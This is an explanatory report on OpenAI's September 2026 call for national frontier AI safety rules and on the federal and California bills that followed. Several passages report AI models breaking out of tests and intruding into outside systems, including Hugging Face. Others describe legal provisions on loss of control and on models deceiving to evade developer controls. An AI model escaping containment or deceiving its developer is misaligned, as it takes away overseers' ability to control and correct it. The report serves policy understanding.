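# What Congress did after OpenAI asked for national AI safety legislation in September 2026

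## What OpenAI asked for and how much time Congress had

The United States has no federal law that sets safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several states have passed their own laws. A small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models that companies agree to submit. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements for frontier models before it adjourned for the year. As of 5 December 2026, Congress was still in session and had not passed them.

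### The post of 9 September

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a blog post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up the research used to build its successors, and that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. AI models from OpenAI and other developers had also got into outside computer systems during testing. Shah (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that these incidents had prompted calls for tighter regulation.

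Lehane fitted the core of the request to Congress into one sentence. It has five items:

- common requirements for testing models and for independent assessment, in which an outside body examines a developer's models and safety measures;
- stronger cybersecurity protections;
- clear rules for incident reporting, meaning a duty to tell the government about specified safety or security failures;
- greater national preparedness;
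- shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human help.

OpenAI asked for mandatory, "capability-based" rules, under which a developer's duties would depend on what its models can do. The post contains no threshold, reporting deadline or penalty, and it doesn't mention CAISI or any other agency that would enforce the rules. Lehane pointed readers to a blueprint that OpenAI had published in June, which contains most of the detail.

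It is less clear whether Lehane wanted a law requiring developers to monitor models for misaligned behavior. By misaligned, he meant that a model pursues an objective in ways that violate what people intended or the limits they set. He called monitoring the most urgent place to start, and wrote that developers should have to watch for such behavior and demonstrate that their safeguards work. But he put this under a heading about industry standards, and presented OpenAI's own monitoring framework as a company-led effort that might later inform federal policy.

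The same passage contains a notice rule that OpenAI had already advocated in California. A developer would have to promptly notify an organization in writing if, during development or evaluation, a model got around that organization's security controls without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Lehane also backed federal reporting of other serious incidents, though OpenAI was still working out which ones the requirement should cover.

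Some press coverage conflated these layers. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, said OpenAI wanted Congress to require monitoring, written notice and an alignment evaluation before deployment. The alignment evaluation was not part of the request. Lehane described it as a step OpenAI had adopted for its own Astra model, before wider use inside the company.

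In the rest of the post, OpenAI addressed audiences other than Congress. It promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted, and to work with other frontier companies on voluntary standards whether or not the government joined in. It also said it would argue abroad for compatible ways of measuring capabilities and managing risk. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely. He wanted governments to set shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop, and wrote that developers should slow down if they could not otherwise meet them. He did not say which government would set the bars or who would order developers to stop.

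The federal rules would apply only to the few well-resourced companies that build the most capable systems, not to startups, small developers or researchers working far from the frontier. Lehane also warned against using frontier rules to regulate open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. He said most of them compete on cost and control and are well behind the frontier. He gave no figure for where the frontier begins, and the federal bills then pending set different thresholds.

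He also did not name a federal bill in the September post. He wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar. Two months earlier, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had singled out a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and called the work in Congress a productive step with many provisions worth supporting.

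### The June blueprint and its evaluator

OpenAI based its September list on *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026). Under that proposal, companies would evaluate their models for severe risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, misalignment and progress toward recursive self-improvement. They would also publish their safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, report critical safety incidents, secure the weights of unreleased models, and protect employees who raise concerns. Companies that failed to do so would face enforceable consequences. OpenAI took most of these proposals from existing state laws.

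In the newer part, Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for an evaluation for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Between releases, organizations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments, with recursive self-improvement as an early priority.

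The blueprint also recommends that, once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, Congress preempt, or override, state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. OpenAI (2026) took the same position in a public policy agenda dated 3 June.

All five of the September items appear in some form in the June blueprint, but the September request is broader. In June, OpenAI proposed that companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models". The models that got into outside systems did so during testing, so a law with the June wording might well not have covered those incidents. The September notice rule covers development and evaluation, and OpenAI's planned monitoring covers internal use.

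Preemption does not appear in the September post. Lehane urged states to keep raising their standards and said that harmonizing their laws did not mean freezing them. But he did not withdraw the June position, so a legislator could not tell from the post whether OpenAI still wanted federal law to override state laws, and if so when.

OpenAI's requests were also in tension over pace. In June it wanted CAISI to take on new duties one at a time, each with the money and people to do it, but in September it wanted a statute by the end of the session. Congress could in principle do both by passing a law in December, but under the blueprint testing would become mandatory only once CAISI was ready.

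The sharpest criticism of the design came from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that published a line-by-line reading of the blueprint on 18 June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argued that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission works more like a government testing team attached to a disclosure rule than like a gate. A developer who disagreed with a CAISI finding could release the model anyway and face some embarrassment, plus the risk of a lawsuit if something went badly wrong. Khan thought this combination of testing, disclosure and liability was workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because liability cannot undo the harm.

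Khan said the deadline makes this worse, because a model is released automatically if CAISI has too much work to finish evaluating it in time. Khan suggested that Congress either give CAISI enough funding for the number of evaluations it has to do or change what happens when it runs late, for instance by giving it a time-limited extension instead of allowing automatic release.

Khan granted that the design has a respectable purpose, since it keeps a single government censor from deciding whether a company can release its product. Eight days after the blueprint, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had instead proposed a testing regime, modeled on aviation safety, that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

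Khan raises two other problems that matter if Congress legislates quickly. First, preemption can take effect immediately, but test methods and qualified assessors take years to develop. If Congress preempted state laws before those were ready, there could be a period with no working state or federal law. Second, the blueprint never defines "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term. Khan compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of the incidents it covers.

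The September post does not address the main criticism, because it does not specify whether an evaluator could stop a release or what happens when a deadline passes. The passage on shared safety bars could support a stronger power, since an unenforced bar would not slow anyone down. But Lehane committed only OpenAI to slowing or stopping, under its own preparedness framework. Anyone drafting a bill from the two documents would have had to assume that the June answer still held.

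### Reverse federalism and four California bills

OpenAI calls its strategy for the states "reverse federalism". Under this plan, states first pass similar frontier safety laws, which together form an informal national standard. Congress then writes that standard into federal law. By September, states could model their laws on those of California, New York and Illinois. In his July post, Lehane said the state laws should all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that extra provisions would produce a patchwork, and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

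The September endorsements are somewhat at odds with that warning. OpenAI announced its support for four California bills, all of which had already passed the legislature. SB 813 concerns the kind of technical assessment that Lehane had wanted to leave to the federal government. The conflict is only partial, because state officials would decide which private bodies are competent to test models and would not test models themselves. Lehane acknowledged his preference for federal assessment but said that, without federal action, California could help set the rules for who is qualified to assess AI. He also wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills it had not endorsed before, because of a recent jump in capabilities.

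Governor Gavin Newsom signed all four.

| Bill | Subject | Signed in 2026 | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Designation of independent verification organizations | 9 September | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors | 9 September | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| SB 1119 | Children's use of companion chatbots | 10 September | Main duties start 1 July 2027 |
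| AB 1864 | Screening of synthetic DNA orders and equipment | 30 September | Some duties wait until 13 October 2027 |

Reports differ on the day of the first two signatures. Stanciuc dated them to Tuesday, 8 September. Shah and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) dated them to Wednesday, 9 September, which matches the official record reproduced in *SB 813* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. The legislature sent SB 813 to Newsom at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, which may have caused the confusion.

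SB 813 is weaker than some descriptions suggest, because no developer has to hire an independent verification organization. These are outside bodies, approved by government, that audit or test a developer's models and safety measures. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called the framework "voluntary" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the application rules, the approval criteria and the procedure for removing an organization that misleads the agency or has a conflict of interest. A developer may pay the organization that assesses it, at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the state's standards would count as relevant evidence but would not settle the case.

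AB 1405 is stricter but takes effect later. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering with the state. A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or accept an audit if a financial or business tie would impair its independence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua, it objected that California would be setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still in development.

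The other two bills have little to do with frontier models. SB 1119 requires risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use. It also sets a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The final text of AB 1864 requires companies that synthesize DNA or sell DNA synthesis machines to follow a 2024 federal screening framework, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day for violators (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026).

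The endorsements are limited evidence of what OpenAI would support in Washington. OpenAI made them after the legislature's last votes, and it endorsed the two auditing bills on the day they were signed. The auditing laws also let developers skip independent assessment altogether, so they require less than OpenAI was asking Congress to require.

Newsom treated the state laws as insufficient. In his signing statement, he called on the federal government for "robust, national regulations" (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). He also continued to act at the state level. On 18 September he issued an executive order meant to bring in independent oversight sooner and to help develop a "kill switch" for AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). On 18 November, the state released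 its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### How a bill becomes law

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. Before that, its sponsors may publish a discussion draft for comment, but Congress cannot vote on a draft. An introduced bill goes to a committee, which may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee.

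The House passes bills by a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The Senate also passes bills by majority, but senators can prolong debate, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. Neither party held 60 seats in 2026, so a contested AI bill needed support from both.

A bill also needed time on the Senate floor. To end debate, senators must file a motion, wait until the second day of session after filing it, and vote. Up to 30 more hours of debate may follow. Opponents can force senators to go through this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, so a disputed bill can take a week or more.

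Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The president has ten days to act, not counting Sundays. If Congress adjourns within that period and so prevents the bill's return, the bill dies unless the president has signed it. A president can therefore block a bill passed shortly before adjournment simply by not signing it.

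Both chambers have faster ways to pass a bill. In the Senate, a senator can ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill immediately, and it passes without a recorded vote unless even one senator objects. This suits bills that nobody opposes, though senators also use it to make an opponent object in public. The House can use a procedure that limits debate and amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting.

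The other shortcut is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels it must pass. Late in the year, that is usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, but it can also be a bill that funds the government. The attached measure does not have to compete for its own floor time, but the leaders who negotiate the final text must agree to it, and they tend to drop anything that might keep the larger bill from passing.

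The 119th Congress, which first met in January 2025, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the committee work and votes must start over.

### The days that were left

The 119th Congress had 116 days left when Lehane published his post, but far fewer of those were working days. In an election year, members of both chambers usually go home to campaign for most or all of October and return after the vote, which in 2026 fell on 3 November. In the "lame duck" session that follows, the old members, including those who have lost or are retiring, sit until the new Congress takes over. Congress normally breaks for Thanksgiving during this session and tries to finish before Christmas. Shah reported that adjournment was planned for December but didn't give a day.

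The count below is an estimate based on the usual schedule, which the leaders of each chamber set and often change. It assumes that both chambers would leave at the end of September, come back on 9 November, take Thanksgiving week off and stop on 18 December, and it leaves out federal holidays. The last column counts only Tuesdays to Thursdays, because members often spend part of Monday and Friday traveling.

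| Period in 2026 | Weekdays | Tuesdays to Thursdays |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 30 September | 16 | 10 |
| 1 October to 6 November (campaign and election) | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 20 November | 9 | 5 |
| 23 to 27 November (Thanksgiving week) | 0 | 0 |
| 30 November to 18 December | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 24 |

On these assumptions, Congress had between 24 and 40 days when both chambers could act, more than half of them after the election. An early recess in either chamber would reduce that number, and a session that ran up to Christmas would add a few days. AI legislation also had to share the time with other bills. Bills to keep federal agencies open need time in September because the government's financial year ends on the 30th, and the defense bill usually takes up much of December.

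A frontier safety bill that started from scratch on 9 September would have needed a committee markup, a House vote, the votes of 60 senators and the president's signature within that span. Congress rarely passes a contested bill that fast through regular order, so the shortcuts mattered more than they would have in the spring. By 5 December, the same pattern left ten weekdays before 18 December and 29 days before every unpassed bill expired.

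## The federal proposals already before Congress

With so little time left, OpenAI's request depended largely on proposals members of Congress had already written. The two main ones on 9 September 2026 were S. 2938 and H.R. 9925. S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in federal testing. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. It would also override state laws on the same subjects, which Congress had been arguing about doing for more than a year.

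### The preemption disputes of 2025

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use. Supporters shortened the moratorium to five years to try to save it, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

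Republican leaders tried again that December, looking for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but they left it out after members of both parties objected. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list, and asked his advisers for a legislative proposal. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

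Charlie Bullock, who researches AI law, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". He supports federal safety rules but has criticized broad preemption. According to Bullock, Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. Obernolte accepted real duties for developers, and Trahan accepted limits on the states.

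### The state laws at stake

California, New York and Illinois had each passed a frontier law that a federal statute might displace. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum sets out the main differences:

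| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Filings on who owns the developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Independent audits, whistleblower protection, ownership filings |

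Bullock thinks these laws were an important start but are hard for a state to enforce well. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing very little. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework describes its practices in little detail, and California has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, the developer pays its own auditor, and the law does not give the state express power to write rules for auditors. Bullock expects auditors there to compete for business by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could write minimum standards for both frameworks and auditors, so a federal law could improve on the state laws even if it copied their requirements almost word for word.

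### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would let it classify some of the tests. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would look for "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines to cover loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties or competition.

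S. 2938 would require developers to take part in the program and give the department the information it requested. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it deployed the system anyway. This is stricter than OpenAI's June blueprint, which allows automatic release after a missed deadline. But it is not licensing, which requires government approval before a developer can release a model. Developers would comply with S. 2938 by taking part, and the bill sets no standard that their models must meet.

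S. 2938 also has no preemption clause, so states could keep their laws and the bill would add a federal test. That made it simpler than the House proposals, and supporters pressed for a Senate vote on it later in September.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026, two days after OpenAI's blueprint. Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin joined them. Obernolte said the sponsors wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

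Most of the draft had little to do with frontier safety. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists grants for AI education, new labor statistics, notices to workers when AI contributes to a mass layoff, cybersecurity information sharing and a national computing resource for researchers. The frontier rules and the preemption clause took up part of the first of the draft's four titles.

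On 23 July the same six members introduced a heavily revised version of that part as the 74-page FRONTIER Act. The table compares the text of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with that of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
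| Basic reporting duties | Developers with over $50 million in revenue the year before | Any developer of a frontier model |
| Published safety framework | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Licensed independent verification organization | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
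| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no money authorized |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Preemption | State laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | State duties on developers in three subject areas, with no end date |

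The new thresholds add requirements for some companies and remove them for others. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would have had no obligations under the June draft, but it would have to report incidents under the July bill. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue would have needed a licensed verification organization under the draft but would not need one under the bill.

The change of regulator matters for OpenAI's request because the company's blueprint was built around CAISI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives CAISI's current budget as $15 million a year, so the draft would have authorized more than six times as much. The July bill does not mention CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the only income the bill provides is a registration fee that may cover the cost of registration.

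Dropping the whistleblower section may remove less protection than it seems to. Bullock had called the draft's version nearly redundant because it protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, and state laws already do that. Bullock wanted protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did.

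### What developers would have to do

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Developers would not have to publish a report for a model they use only internally.

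Large frontier developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It would set out the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how the company tests for them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements. Each year an auditor with no financial tie to the company would check whether it had followed its framework. The company would also have to register and, about every three months, send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.

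Very large frontier developers would also retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This review is meant to catch a weak framework, which an audit could miss if the company had kept every promise in it. The organization would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organization would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether it was adequate. The public would get a redacted version.

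Both the framework and the assessment depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
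- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The verification organization then checks whether the developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This test is loose because someone who expects a model to greatly speed up medical research could accept a considerable chance of disaster, and the bill does not specify whose estimates count. Regulations might tighten it, since the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments.

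Bullock's complaint about enforcement in the draft also applies, though less strongly, to the bill. A very large developer must hire the organization, give it access and answer its findings, or pay up to $1 million per violation per day. But the bill does not list failing to carry out the recommended fixes as a violation. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could close the gap, but a court might doubt that the phrase authorizes much.

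### Incident reports and emergency orders

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Four things qualify: unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If people face imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The penalty would again be up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who choose to receive the reports.

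The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same week the public learned that OpenAI models had broken out of a test. Houchin called that exactly the kind of incident that companies should not keep behind closed doors (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would probably cover the incident as a loss of control if the model was above the threshold, but it does not define "loss of control." *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Subramanyam wanted to go further. By late August, the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had prompted him to ask for new language on containing models.

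The largest addition in July was a power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The steps are:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
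2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. Developers would not need permission before releasing a model, so this proposal too falls short of licensing. But it goes further than OpenAI's blueprint, which gave the government no power to block a model. Another July proposal, the Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill, also concerned shutting off AI systems.

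The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Six weeks earlier, on 12 June, the Trump administration had used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock cited the episode as a reason for Congress to act, arguing that the government had improvised with powers written for other purposes and had given the company no due process. The clause might not prevent a repeat, since an administration could justify an export order on other national security grounds.

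### Which models the threshold would miss

The July bill kept the June draft's threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer has to count all the operations used to train a model, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, so the bill does not treat the result as a frontier model. Another 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the bill would then apply.

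This rule would leave out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used considerably fewer. The bill's wider way of counting would not bring these models back in, because Kaplan's figure already includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that was noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

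Anthropic did not say which models fell below the threshold. In a reply on the same forum page, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 did, and pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 being above it. If that is right, the bill would cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss many of its other capable ones.

It would also still cover Anthropic as a company, since one model above the 10^26 line makes its maker a frontier developer. But nearly all the duties apply to frontier models. For a Claude model below the line, Anthropic would not have to publish a release report, include the model in its safety framework, or report an incident if the model escaped from a test. The Secretary of Commerce could not order the company to stop using the model unless it derived from one already under an emergency order. A developer that kept all its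 models below the line would have no duties under the proposal.

The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill allows the Under Secretary to "increase" the threshold but provides no way to lower it. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to take account of better algorithms, which let developers reach a given capability with less computing power. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time, so only Congress could resolve the conflict between this instruction and the Under Secretary's limited power.

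States would also have trouble filling the gap. The federal duties apply only to frontier models, but the preemption clause covers state duties on developers of any "AI model". A state could not require a developer to report that a smaller model had escaped, even though federal law would not require it either. Existing state laws use the same 10^26 threshold, so they do not cover these smaller models now, but without a federal law a state could lower its threshold. S. 2938 does not cover them either, but states could still lower their thresholds under it.

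A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the number of training operations before training ends, and because it spares small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless. But OpenAI asked Congress for duties that depend on what a model can do, and Anthropic's figures suggest that by 2026 the number of training operations had become a poor guide to a model's capabilities.

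### The argument over the three-year preemption

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws by making their main requirements national. It said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, on labeling AI-generated content. Roll Call noted that the text of the draft does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting state laws.

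The sponsors argued that developers of national products should have one set of rules. In July, Peters called for uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", and Obernolte said developers needed clear rules. Trahan's office added that AB 2013 applies to startups and open-source developers as well as large laboratories, whereas the draft put its transparency duties on frontier developers. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules even if the administration did not. Trahan's office said the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject as the technology changed. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the draft but objected to what its policy director, Patrick Hedger, called an aggressive auditing regime.

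Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that existing state rules would become the most any state could require, just as new harms were appearing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify taking power from the states. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

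Bullock answered that no better federal framework had appeared, but opposed the draft because of its preemption clause. The draft defined development to include choosing training goals, training, fine-tuning and pre-release evaluation. A state law written to regulate the sale of a chatbot might be impossible to obey without retraining it, and courts have often judged state laws by their effect rather than their wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On that reasoning, Bullock expected the draft to override Texas's rules against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and thought it might also override several states' laws on chatbots and children.

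Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a three-year ban would mainly block those they would have passed from 2027 through 2029, when models would be more dangerous and voters more concerned. The draft's sunset would only partly have addressed this. CAISI's new powers and the verification system would have expired along with the preemption after three years, which would have put some pressure on Congress to renew them together, but this would not have helped a state that saw a new danger in the first year.

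Bullock did accept Congress overriding state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes close to that. Its preemption clause covers those three subjects where they concern catastrophic risk, and expressly protects state laws on children's safety, general consumer and civil rights laws, rules for companies that only use AI, and states' own purchases. California's training-data law would probably survive. The two auditing laws that Newsom signed on 9 September probably would too, because SB 813 is voluntary for developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. The July version of the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

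The sponsors also removed the three-year limit. That undercuts Trahan's own argument from June, because nothing in the July bill would force Congress to return to the subject. If the federal rules were weak or unenforced, the states would remain shut out until Congress passed another law.

The clause has two further drafting problems. First, it bars state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. The sponsors plainly meant otherwise, but a court would have to decide. Second, the clause has no separate start date, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill, while the federal duties would start later. If the president had signed it on 18 December 2026, the Under Secretary would have had until 16 June 2027 to write the main rules and open the channel for incident reports, and developers would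 have had until 18 December 2027 to publish their frameworks. Verification organizations would have started later still, since very large developers get a year from the first license to hire one. For at least the first six months, there could have been neither an enforceable state law nor a working federal system, the gap Khan had warned about when she reviewed OpenAI's blueprint.

### Where the bills stood on 9 September

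LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act after 23 July, when the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Subramanyam was pressing for a markup in September. The referral to two committees made a quick markup harder, although the Speaker could limit each committee's time.

The Senate had referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. The Great American AI Act had no committee because its sponsors never introduced it. Trahan later published a revised frontier bill in November.

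## The Senate in September: stalled talks and blocked bills

In early September, people close to the Senate had little hope that S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act would pass that year. They had more hope for an AI safety bill whose text was not public. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Semafor, 10 September) that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on the bill, and that sources called it the only viable option before 2027. By 29 September, talks on the bill had stalled, and a single objection had blocked each of two other AI bills on the Senate floor.

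### The talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

Together, the three senators could do much of what passing a bill requires. Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee, which would hold the markup. Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was majority leader and so had the most control over floor time. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, could help find the Democratic votes needed to reach 60.

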